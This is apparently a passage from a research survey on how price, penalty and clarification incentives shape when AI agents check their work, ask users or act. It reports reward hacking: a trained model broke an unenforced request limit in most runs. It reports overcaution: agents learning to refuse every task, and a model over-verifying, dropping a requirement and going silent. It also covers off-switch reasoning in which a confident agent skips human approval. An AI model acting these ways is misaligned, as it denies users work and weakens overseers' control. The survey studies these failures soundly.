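Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether a stated threshold or the wording of the prompt has more effect on how often models abstain. The prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and t points for abstaining, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. The test covered 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% when t was 0.75. With that line included, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the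 rate by 0.8 percentage points. The models also barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that an answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers.

A model that becomes more cautious after a warning therefore hasn't necessarily weighed the stakes. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that four leading models in an earlier study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored higher by always abstaining.

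Training can teach a model to respond to stated stakes, but so far only weakly. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems with a penalty for errors, stated in the prompt, that varied from 0 to 10. Its abstention rate rose by 8 percentage points across that range, compared with 34 points across separate models each trained with a fixed penalty. A model trained only at the average penalty did slightly better than the one given the penalty in its prompt. They suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training.

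Yet models have learned to respond strongly to the price of computation, as they do with the effort tags used by Ye and colleagues and with DeepSeek's numbered effort setting. This may be because a price on tokens or calls affects the reward of nearly every successful rollout, while a penalty for errors affects only the rollouts that go wrong. If so, an agent may learn from its prompt to save computation more easily than it learns to be careful when a mistake would be serious.

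Software outside the model can weigh these costs instead. Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a gate that examines each action before the agent takes it. The gate finds the remembered facts the action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and compares the possible loss with the cost of checking. It then lets the action proceed, runs a check or declines the action. Wang and colleagues tested the gate in a simulated environment after secretly changing some of the facts in the agent's memory.

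| Policy | Harmful approvals (%) | Cost of checks | Actions approved (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67 | 0 | 100 | 68.23 |
| Check everything | 23.67 | 1.976 | 62.67 | 74.58 |
| Fixed rule with the same information | 0 | 1.843 | 38.83 | 72.34 |
| AMV-Guard | 0 | 1.219 | 44.17 | 73.91 |

The gate reduced checking costs by a third compared with the fixed rule and approved more actions, none of them harmful. Checking everything cost more and was less safe, presumably because that policy went ahead even when a fact had no reliable check. In a second environment, a simpler version of the gate reduced checking costs by 21.3%, with a small drop in task success. Someone still has to supply the losses from errors. Here the researchers could set them from training examples with known outcomes, but a business may not know how much it would lose from a wrong delivery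 or a deleted record until it happens.

### Training with rare, large losses

A developer could instead put realistic losses into the training tasks. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the average loss is about 2, which is enough to make testing every patch worthwhile at a price of 0.03. But the agent would rarely incur the large loss. An important task comes up once in 1,000 rollouts, and an unchecked patch is wrong 2% of the time, so the large loss occurs about once in 50,000 rollouts. Until then, skipping the tests earns slightly more reward on average than running them. Standard GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the spread of rewards in each group, so a single failure in a group gets the same advantage whether it loses 1 or 1,000.

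Researchers who train financial trading systems have a similar problem with market crashes. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) trained a neural network to minimize an investment's conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Few examples fall in that range, so they fitted a statistical model of extreme values to the ones they had. Under ordinary conditions the network behaved much like one trained without that model, but it lost less in extreme scenarios. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) adds the same risk measure when training agents that use websites.

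In the billing example, an objective based only on the worst 1% of cases strongly favours testing. Without tests, 2% of patches fail, so every case in the worst 1% loses 1,000. With tests, 0.2% fail and the average loss in the worst 1% is about 200. But the same objective also favours testing when a failure loses only 1, even though testing then isn't worthwhile on average. It makes the agent more cautious everywhere, and it can't reflect a harm that the training reward leaves out.

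Another approach is to make the rare failures more common in training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) does this by sampling outputs with low rewards, because ordinary sampling produces too few for the model to learn from. For a coding agent, the developer could include many more high-stakes tasks in training than the agent will meet in use. But if the agent can't tell those tasks from ordinary ones, it will check the ordinary ones too often.

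Large penalties for errors can also teach an agent to refuse tasks. Suppose a right patch scores 1, a wrong one scores −1,000, declining scores 0, and each independent check subtracts 0.03. The expected reward for submitting is about −19 with no check, about −1 after one check, and 0.74 after two. An agent that hasn't yet learned to run two different checks will do better by declining every task, and it may get stuck doing so, like the agents that stopped calling tools.

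Mohamadi and colleagues saw both a temporary and a lasting version of this. With a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, their model at one point declined 97% of the easy puzzles but later declined only 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything. They used the GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, so the size of the penalty had its full effect.

### Penalties for recorded violations

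Some harmful actions leave a record even when the task succeeds, and the developer can penalize those directly. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete computing jobs with the help of an outside service. The model's instructions limited how many requests it could send, but the software didn't enforce the limit. Exceeding it produced more real work and so a higher reward. One version was trained on this reward alone, while another also lost 1 point whenever the record of a run contained a violation.

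The penalty changes the best strategy only if it exceeds what the agent gains by breaking the rule. If the agent can earn at most 0.6 within the limit and 0.9 beyond it, the penalty must be more than 0.3. The table shows the results when the instructions set a tight limit, with 48 attempts for each version.

| Result | Before training | Task reward only | With violation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
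| Runs with a violation (%) | 27.1 | 75.0 | 8.3 |
| Tasks completed without a violation (%) | 72.9 | 25.0 | 91.7 |
| Average work done | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

Training on task reward alone made the model more productive and far more likely to break the rule. The penalty removed most of the violations and most of the extra work that depended on them. When the instructions allowed more requests, the penalized model used them, and its work rose to 0.965, compared with 0.999 for the model trained on task reward alone. The penalized model had learned to respond to the stated limit, not just to avoid the service.

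Some of this carried over to tasks that called for something close to a check. In one set of 32 tasks, of a kind neither model had trained on, the agent had to publish work with a valid test report, but the owner changed the rules after the report had passed. The penalized model renewed its evidence before publishing more often than the model trained on task reward alone. It completed 89.1% of these tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the other model.

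The penalty worked less well when Shen added it after a model had already learned to break the rules. Violations fell but didn't disappear. Even when tasks that reward rule-breaking made up only a quarter of the training mixture, the model profited from a violation in 97.9% of runs after 128 training updates.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalizes the individual action that breaks a rule instead of the whole run. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, this reduced harmful actions such as destructive commands from 3.71 per run to 0.66. The model also took about three times as many productive actions, so it hadn't simply become passive. Success rates were similar but very low, at 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more capable agent could keep its success rate under such a penalty.

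When Li and Shi removed the reward for completing the task and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every training run, because doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid a violation. They therefore pair each penalty with a small credit for the correct action, such as verifying a precondition before making a change, and start training with a few examples of that action. This credit could also offset a price on computation. If the billing tests cost 0.03 and earn a credit of 0.02, their net cost is 0.01, which is less than the 0.018 the agent gains by running them when a wrong patch loses only the task reward. The agent then has a reason to run the tests even though training understates the real loss from a wrong patch.

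Neither experiment tested a penalty for violations together with a price on computation, but the condition for checking suggests how large the penalty would have to be. Suppose a wrong patch loses the task reward of 1 and also breaks a recorded rule. At a cost of 0.03, testing is worthwhile if the total loss is above 1.67, so the penalty must exceed 0.67 if the record catches every violation. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must exceed 6.7. If the patch overcharges customers without breaking a recorded rule, no penalty of this kind will make the agent run the tests.

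## Experiments on whether priced agents check before they act

In theory, an agent trained with a price on computation skips only the checks that aren't worth their price. Few experiments have examined whether trained agents behave this way. Ding and colleagues ran the most direct one, using tasks simple enough to calculate how much checking was worthwhile. Their agent, trained with a price on every test, kept testing before it acted whatever the price, even where testing first reduced its reward.

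### The box game

The first experiment used a game based on a search problem that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1979. One of three boxes holds a prize worth 1, and some boxes are more likely to hold it than others. On each turn the player either checks a box, which reveals whether the prize is there, or commits to a box, which ends the game. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ, so a right choice after two checks earns γ².

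The player only ever needs to consider the likeliest remaining box. If its current probability is q, the value of the game is

V = max{ q, γ × [q + (1 − q) × V(rest)] }

where V(rest) is the value of playing on without that box. The first term is the value of committing now, and the second is the value of checking first. With one box left, V is 1, because the player knows where the prize is.

Ding and colleagues also give a one-line version of this policy, which is to commit if the most likely box's probability is above γ and otherwise check that box. Committing above γ is right, because a player who checks can't earn more than γ. But checking below γ can be a mistake. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and γ is 0.6. Under the one-line rule, the player checks, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. But the expected reward is 0.50 for committing and only 0.6 × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6] = 0.48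 for checking first. If the first box is empty, the player still has to choose between two equally likely boxes, and a second check reduces the reward again. The one-line rule is reliable only with two boxes, where one check is enough to identify the right box. The experiment scored players against the full formula, so this error doesn't affect the results.

Qwen3-8B played 100 games with different probabilities and discount factors. The table shows how it did with and without the probabilities in its prompt, and with reasoning on or off.

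| Player | Games that matched the best policy (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11 | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning | 23 | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20 | 0.436 |
| Probabilities and reasoning | 94 | 0.625 |
| Best policy | 100 | 0.649 |

A player who doesn't know the probabilities can match the best policy only by luck, so the 23% isn't evidence of poor reasoning. The 94% is more informative because it shows that a small model, once it has the probabilities, can weigh the benefit of a check against the reward lost by checking. In one game the probabilities were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ was 0.2. The model calculated that committing to the second box was worth 0.68 and checking it first only 0.192, so it committed. With its reasoning turned off, it checked the first two boxes, found both empty and chose the third, by which time a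 right choice earned only 0.04.

### Searching before answering

Real tasks seldom come with such numbers. In the second task, the same model answered 1,000 questions about obscure facts and could search once before answering each one. Searching multiplied its reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. As in Gul and colleagues' search model, an agent should answer from memory only if its chance of being right is higher than the discounted value of searching. An agent that always searched was right 58% of the time, but the discount reduced its reward for each correct answer.

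The model badly misjudged how likely it was to answer correctly from memory. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. It answered only 23% of the questions correctly from memory, so most of this gap must have been overconfidence. An agent that relied on such estimates would hardly ever search. Ding and colleagues fitted a correction on separate questions, which reduced the gap to 3 points, and put the corrected estimate in the prompt. They call this approach Calibrate-Then-Act.

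The benefit was small. The average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293, and the share of questions on which the model searched rose from 61.4% to 65.3%, with a larger share of the searches made when the penalty for searching was low. Both versions did better than never searching (0.226) or always searching (0.213). The experiment included only untrained agents. Ding and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning would be more likely to teach a model particular facts than to correct its confidence, but they didn't test this.

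### Reading a file of unknown format

They did train agents on the third task. The agent has to answer a question about a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which one marks quotations, or whether to skip the first row. The file's name contains hints, such as an "eu" that makes semicolons more likely. For each unknown, the agent can run a test that always gives the right answer. It can also run code based on a guess and try again if the code fails. Each test and each run of code discounts the reward at a rate stated in the prompt. In training, a run of code discounted the reward as much as half a test, one test, two tests or four tests.

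Whether an agent should test before running its code depends on how much each action reduces the reward. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.8, and the most likely format is right 30% of the time. If running the code multiplies the reward by about 0.89, half the discount of a test, then doing all three tests first earns 0.46, while running the code first and testing only if it fails earns 0.56 on average. If running the code multiplies the reward by about 0.41, the same as four tests, then testing first earns 0.21 and running the code first earns 0.18 on average.

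Neither the untrained model nor the copy trained on the discounted reward ran the code first at any of the four prices. An agent that responded to prices would sometimes have done so.

| Agent | Tests per task | Code runs per task | Right answers (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8 | 0.229 |
| Untrained, with probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5 | 0.240 |
| Trained | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7 | 0.259 |
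| Trained, with probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1 | 0.268 |

Training removed about half a test per task and raised accuracy, but the agent still always began with a test. In one task where code was expensive, it reasoned that a file ending in ".tsv" probably used tabs, but tested this anyway "to be safe", without comparing the prices. It may have kept testing first because it already did so before training. If none of the rollouts ran the code first, the agent couldn't learn that doing so sometimes earned more reward, just as agents that had stopped calling tools couldn't learn what a call would have gained.

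The probabilities in the table came from a small separate program that Ding and colleagues trained to predict a file's format from its name. It was right 67% of the time, about the best possible, because they had drawn the formats partly at random. With these predictions in its prompt, the agent did sometimes run the code first, but less often as the penalty for running it increased.

The predictions helped mainly at prices where habitually testing first was a mistake. They raised the trained agent's reward by 0.022 at the lowest price for running code and by 0.012 when a run and a test had the same price, but made no significant difference at the two higher prices. A fixed rule of running the likeliest code first did about as well as the agent trained with predictions, except when the price of a run was four times that of a test. A developer who knows that the prices won't vary may therefore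 do nearly as well with a simple rule.

Poor predictions may be worse than none. When Ding and colleagues corrupted the predictions so that only 52% were right, the average reward fell to 0.251. The agent trained without predictions averaged 0.259, though the difference may be due to chance. Predictions that were often wrong but made with 95% confidence lowered the reward to 0.203, and the agent ran code 2.26 times per task.

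In this task, the tests are never wrong, and a failed guess does no harm beyond requiring another run. An agent may be less cautious where checks are unreliable or the first wrong action can't be undone.

### A bonus for finishing in fewer rounds

A charge seems to have made agents less careful in an experiment that Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated security exercises in which it had to gain administrator access to a test computer within 20 rounds. A round is one call to the model plus all the tool calls it requests in that call.

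Normann and colleagues compared four rewards. In each, a run earned 1 for success and −1 for failure, and lost 0.05 if the agent made an invalid tool call or none when it needed one. The round bonus added 1 − (rounds ÷ 20) to successful runs. The time bonus added at most 0.1 to successful runs, and shrank as the model and its tool calls took longer. The table shows success on exercises the agents hadn't trained on. The best version is the one the researchers selected from those they saved during training.

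| Reward | Best version, success within 5 rounds (%) | Best version, success within 20 rounds (%) | End of training, success within 20 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50 | 88 | 83 |
| Success and round bonus | 80 | 90 | 75 |
| Success and time bonus | 67 | 90 | 87 |
| Success and both bonuses | 63 | 87 | 79 |

The round bonus on its own produced the fastest agent and did no visible harm early in training, but by the end, agents trained with it had success rates 8 points lower than those trained without it, whether or not the reward also included the time bonus. Under all four rewards, success on new exercises fell while success on the training exercises stayed high, so every agent had become too specialised to its training. The round bonus seems to have made this worse. Normann and colleagues suggest that it rewarded agents for trying familiar methods before seeing any evidence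 that they would work. Both agents trained with the bonus often did this in their first round.

The price of a round was too low to justify such haste on a new machine. An agent that succeeds in round 5 earns 1.75, and one that succeeds in round 6 earns 1.70. If its chance of success in round 5 is 80%, it should spend another round looking around whenever that would raise the chance above about 81.5%. The agents had probably learned on the training exercises that looking around seldom helped, and they kept skipping it even where it would have helped. The distortion from dividing by the spread of rewards can't explain the result either, because this version of training leaves that step out.

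The evidence in the table is limited. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so either 8-point difference alone could be due to chance. The maximum bonus was also much larger for rounds (1) than for time (0.1), and Normann and colleagues didn't try other values, so a weaker round bonus might have done no harm.

### Checks that gain nothing

Current coding agents also show the faults seen in both experiments. The following studies don't compare agents trained with and without a price, so they can show how common a fault is but not whether a price would cause or fix it.

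*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* examined 1,200 runs by four combinations of model and agent software. In 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the combination, the agent reran the same tests without having changed its patch. These repeats accounted for up to 5.39% of the cost of a task. In one case, Claude Code ran a test the same way eight times and got the same error each time.

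Too much caution explains only part of this. Some agents were still trying to get a first usable result, because they didn't know how to run a project's tests or got output that was cut off or unclear. A flat price per call would discourage these attempts too, and could lead an agent to submit its patch without any test result. Other agents had enough evidence but kept revisiting the same diagnosis.

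The researchers then tried to reduce waste without pricing or retraining by adding seven general principles to the agents' instructions. The agents were to learn how a project's tests work, capture the output, and rerun tests only after a code change or when new evidence justified it. Total cost fell by 7.88% to 41.73% in six of eight settings, and the share of solved tasks fell measurably in only one, by 1.5 points. Repeated tests fell by up to 39% in some settings but rose by 46% in another, from about 0.5 to 0.7 per task. Most of the savings must therefore have come from other changes, such as rereading less code.

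On longer tasks, checking can take time away from the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "unproductive self-verification" among the model's weaknesses, and describes runs in which the model spent hours debugging a system for checking results it didn't yet have. In one test, Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model, delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. In one attempt it dropped the requirement to avoid the second protein and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced nothing and went silent for the last eight hours.

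Opus 5 spent too long on checks in this test despite a hard deadline. The evidence is only three runs. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, doubts that these runs show a real limit on the model, because a sensible user would have stepped in and the effort setting may have been too high.

Early users of Opus 5 inside the company saw it recheck answers it had already verified, especially at higher effort, while some early outside users found that it investigated too little. Penalizing all computation at the same rate might reduce the rechecking but would probably make the insufficient investigation worse.

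### Mistakes that later work builds on

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when an agent misses a mistake and keeps working. They gave ten coding agents 280 series of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of real software projects. The agent started each request from the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests graded its work on every request, but the agent never saw the results.

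When given each request separately, on sound code, the agents completed 95% on average. When they worked through requests in series of 20, only 51% of the series ended with every hidden test passing. At a 95% success rate per request, about 36% of series would be expected to contain no mistakes (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The actual share was 39%, and in some other series the agent later happened to repair the damage.

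One mistake also makes the next more likely. Agents failed the same request 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from broken code than when they started from the developers' code. The undetected mistakes caused the extra failures, not the use of machine-written code in itself. When the agents' earlier work had passed all the hidden tests, they did nearly as well building on it as on the developers' code, with an average difference of 1 point.

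The agents tested their work before submitting it, but their tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. So d, the share of errors a check catches, was small in the condition p × d × L > c. Lowering c would lead to more testing but not many more corrections. The agents were also unreliable reviewers. When Cuadron and Gupta asked whether a finished piece of code was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

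An outside check helped more. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. The share of completed series rose from 51% to 59%. The repairs took 47 to 294 extra model calls per series, depending on the model, and sometimes broke features that had worked. In a trial with two of the models, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped as much as about three rounds of telling it only that verification had failed.

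Training on single tasks leaves out the harm a mistake does to later work. Suppose an undetected mistake makes each of the next ten requests 9 percentage points more likely to fail. The total expected loss is then 1 + 10 × 0.09 = 1.9 requests, but a reward based on one task counts only the request where the mistake was made. An agent trained to skip a check whenever its price exceeds the benefit on that one task will skip some checks that are well worth running in a long project.

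### Why the charges had different effects

An agent given a price knows what a check costs, but it also needs to know how likely the check is to reveal a mistake. The box game gave the agent the exact probability, and the file-reading task gave it a rough estimate. A coding agent that can't tell its right patches from its wrong ones has no good estimate of its own. A developer could perhaps give it one based on records of past work, such as how often similar patches failed, much as the separate program predicted a file's format from its name.

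Varying the price during training wasn't enough by itself to make the file-reading agent adjust how it began. It trained under four relative prices, with the current one always in its prompt, and still started with a test every time. Ye and colleagues had more success with CARE-PO, which taught agents to make fewer tool calls under a "low" effort tag than under a "high" one. Normann and colleagues used one fixed bonus throughout. But nobody has trained the file-reading agent at a single price, so it isn't clear whether varying the price helped keep it careful.

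The results may depend most on whether the penalty also applies to guesses. In the file-reading task, every failed run of code reduced the reward, so guessing was penalised. Under the round bonus, an agent could try six familiar methods in a single round, because it can request several tool calls at once. Looking first and then acting on what it found took at least two rounds, so the bonus penalised looking first. The time bonus counted each of the six attempts separately, which may be why it did no harm. However, its weight was also only a tenth as large, which is an equally good explanation until someone trains the same agent with equal weights.

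## Asking a person before acting

If nobody wrote down whether customers on old contracts should get the new treatment, the billing agent can't find out by running tests. It has to ask or guess. Asking takes few tokens, so a penalty per token hardly discourages it, but it interrupts the user and may hold up the work until the user replies.

Agents do much worse when they don't find out what only the user knows. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) compared the first plans models made when they had to ask for hidden facts with the plans they made when they had every fact from the start. The average loss was between 0.03 and 0.26, depending on the model, when they had all the facts, and between 0.60 and 0.98 when they had to ask, mostly because plans failed outright.

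Agents are also bad at asking questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents looked things up on websites for simulated users who often left out requirements. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of these runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model did so in more than 5%. Across all tasks and models, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had omitted, while 53% were about something the user had already said. A flat penalty per question would discourage both kinds equally. Some models ask too much and others too little. *LHAW* (2026) tested models on long tasks with missing details and found that, in trials where the model asked questions, GPT-5.2 asked too much 38% of the time and Google's Gemini models asked too little 31% of the time.

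### Why an uncertain agent gains by asking

An assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines, is a model in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows what it depends on. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a very simple case. A robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. A rational person will let it proceed only if U is positive, so the gain from waiting is

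Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from asking first is never negative, for the same reason that the value of free information is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose a change to the billing program has a 90% chance of being what the user wants, and is worth 1 if it is and −5 if it isn't. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. Waiting for the user's decision is worth 0.9, so the gain is 0.5.

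Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model includes no charge for asking. If each question subtracts k, the agent should ask only when Δ is greater than k. Let p be the probability that the user wants the change and L the loss if the user doesn't. If going ahead is better than doing nothing, a reliable answer gains (1 − p)L, so the agent should act alone when

p > 1 − k/L

If the agent is charged 0.05 for asking a person and a wrong action carries a loss of 1, it acts without asking when it is more than 95% confident. Raising the charge to 0.2 lowers this threshold to 80%. With a charge of 0.05 and a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 99.995%. An agent trained on the smaller loss would therefore ask too rarely on the real billing system, just as it would skip tests there. The charge here applies only to questions. If it also covered time spent waiting for a person's approval, the agent would have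 a reason to avoid supervision.

People make mistakes too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose the person gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. With p at 0.9 and L at 5, waiting for the verdict is worth 0.76 and acting alone is worth 0.4. With p at 0.99, waiting is worth 0.886 and acting alone is worth 0.94, so a robot this confident does better by not asking, even if asking takes no time or effort. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, when the person is fallible, a robot will leave its off switch working only if the robot is uncertain.

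Asking a question commits the agent to less than handing over an off switch does, because the agent can still decide what to do after hearing the answer. But an agent that is 99% confident would go ahead even if this user said no, so the question would be useless. Answers can also mislead the agent. In one *PersonaCUABench* case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four runs failed.

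Designers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an agent that is too uncertain defers so often that it is hardly useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

### Estimating what an answer is worth

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that estimates the value of a question before asking it. A language model lists several possible user intentions and gives each a weight. For each candidate question, REVOIR simulates how a user with each intention would reply, works out what it would then do, and scores the result. It then subtracts the user's effort in reading and replying, and asks only if the remaining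 value is higher than the value of acting now.

In a test set in a simulated kitchen, REVOIR prepared meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked. The penalty was only 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying every preference earned 1, so it can hardly explain why REVOIR asked so few questions. REVOIR seems to have stopped asking because it estimated that further answers would barely improve the plan.

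These estimates take computation. On a set of ambiguous questions, REVOIR with a small open model asked 1.94 questions per conversation at its tightest setting, while an ordinary agent that alternated reasoning and acting asked 3.80. Their answers were about equally good, but REVOIR used 10,600 tokens and the ordinary agent used 2,600. A penalty on token use alone would therefore favour the ordinary agent, even though it asked the user about twice as many questions.

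REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and the users in these tests were simulated. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made them give dismissive replies a fifth of the time, REVOIR's advantage largely persisted.

### More effort, fewer questions

Longer reasoning didn't make ordinary agents better at deciding when to ask. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low", and its answers improved little and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models used the extra tokens to compose a better answer, without checking whether they had understood the question.

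Hallie describes the same tendency in Claude as a feature of the effort setting. At lower effort, Claude tends to ask the user for context instead of using tokens to work something out. At higher effort, it reads more files and runs more tests before it comes back to the user. The extra work makes sense when the answer is in a file, because it saves the user's attention. But when only the user knows the answer, the agent still has to ask. A user who raises the effort on an ambiguous task to be safe may get more thorough work on the wrong task.

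The unit of pricing matters for the same reason. A price per token encourages the agent to ask a one-line question rather than read a long file, while a price per round of conversation encourages it to read the file.

### Training agents to ask

If a simulated user always gives a helpful answer and questions are free, an agent may learn to ask every time, as Gul and colleagues' models did with a helper that was always right. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, included the cost to the user in the reward:

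reward = accuracy − α × questions − β × words in the answer

The model can ask what the user means, guess, or answer several interpretations at once. The prompt states α and β, and accuracy is scored from 0 to 100. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the model should ask when α is 2 but not when it is 20. Because a lucky guess can earn a high reward, the training method averages the reward of each sequence of moves over all the possible meanings before selecting conversations to train on.

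The trained 9-billion-parameter model asked a question in 54.8% of conversations when the price of asking, α, was 0, in 42.7% when it was 2 and in 18.3% when it was 20. It also adjusted sensibly to prices it hadn't seen in training. Without such training, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the price rose, and Gemini 3 Flash responded only moderately. The trained model was less reliable on individual questions. When the price rose from 0 to 20, only about half of its changes in whether to ask were right.

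*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the log probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the right answer. De Sabbata and colleagues scored reasoning in much the same way. Under a second reward, the model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request and gets nothing for answering one directly.

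The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables. The answer score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Training reward | Asked when ambiguous (%) | Asked when clear (%) | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 8.7 | 3.5 | 0.683 |
| Accuracy and usefulness of reply | 17.1 | 3.6 | 0.736 |
| Accuracy and ambiguity bonus | 76.3 | 16.7 | 0.744 |
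| All three | 87.3 | 26.0 | 0.795 |

When accuracy was the only reward, the model rarely asked questions, even though asking carried no penalty. This was probably because it had never asked any before reinforcement learning. The ambiguity bonus largely fixed this, but it requires someone to label which training requests are ambiguous, and it is the same whether a misunderstanding would be harmless or serious.

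Asking better questions can also let an agent ask fewer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about software tasks, rewarding questions that were relevant and that users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

### When several agents share one person

With a fixed charge per question, every interruption counts as equally burdensome. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the burden of interrupting a person from the time the person takes to answer, the delay to the task and the resources needed to search for the answer instead.

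In one example, the missing fact has a 60% chance of being in old records, and if it is there, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The penalty is 0.1 for each search, 1 for each period of delay, and 1 for the person's time to answer. The person is free in half of all periods. An agent with no other work should ask at once if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8. While it waits, it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. An agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits.

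When several agents depend on the same person, each question also delays the others. Suppose two agents are stuck, losing 4 and 1 per period of delay, and the person is again free half the time. The person should answer the more urgent question first, so the other agent waits two extra periods on average, for an added loss of 2. Wang and colleagues proved that scoring each task on its own cannot always identify the best question to answer next. Their own rule accounts for these delays between pairs of tasks, and it cut total losses by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules in simulations. The rule assumes that people always answer correctly and that the agents know the chances of finding each fact.

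### How people decide whether to ask

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested when people ask for clarification. In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" Uncertainty about the customer's preference made them more likely to ask about it when there were many options, and more likely to list every option when there were few. A model based on expected regret, which equals the value of perfect information, fitted these choices better than versions that ignored uncertainty or the effort of a long answer.

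In the second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask or act when a friend made a request, such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets. Some uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but greater uncertainty raised it no further. The rating rose by only about 4.5 points when the possible mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door, perhaps because asking a friend is so easy that it's worth doing to avoid even a small mistake. Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't vary how burdensome asking was, so the experiments can't show whether people would adjust correctly if it were more burdensome.

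### Correcting mistakes afterwards

An agent can also act first and let the user correct it. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed this, REVOIR at its most generous setting asked 2.58 questions per conversation, down from 5.57, and received 1.27 corrections. Its answers were just as good. The ordinary agent asked more questions than before, even though it needed them less.

Suppose an agent misunderstands a request with probability 1 − p, and let R be the time a correction takes plus any harm done in the meantime. Acting without asking then has an expected loss of (1 − p)R. If the agent has a 30% chance of being wrong, a correction takes two minutes of the user's time and a question takes one, acting first loses 0.6 minutes on average, so the agent shouldn't ask. If a mistake would send wrong bills to hundreds of customers and take 300 minutes to sort out, acting first loses 90 minutes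 on average, so the agent should ask. If the agent deletes data that has no backup, no correction is possible and R is the full loss of the data. The user also has to notice the mistake, which is easy with a wrong answer on the screen but much harder with a wrong rule deep in a billing program.

When an agent needs permission, guessing what the user would say can't replace asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record of what the user has authorised, which changes only when the user verifiably gives, alters or withdraws consent. An agent that is 99% sure the user would agree to a deletion still lacks permission to carry it out, however large the training penalty for asking.

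## Effects on refusals, honesty and readable reasoning

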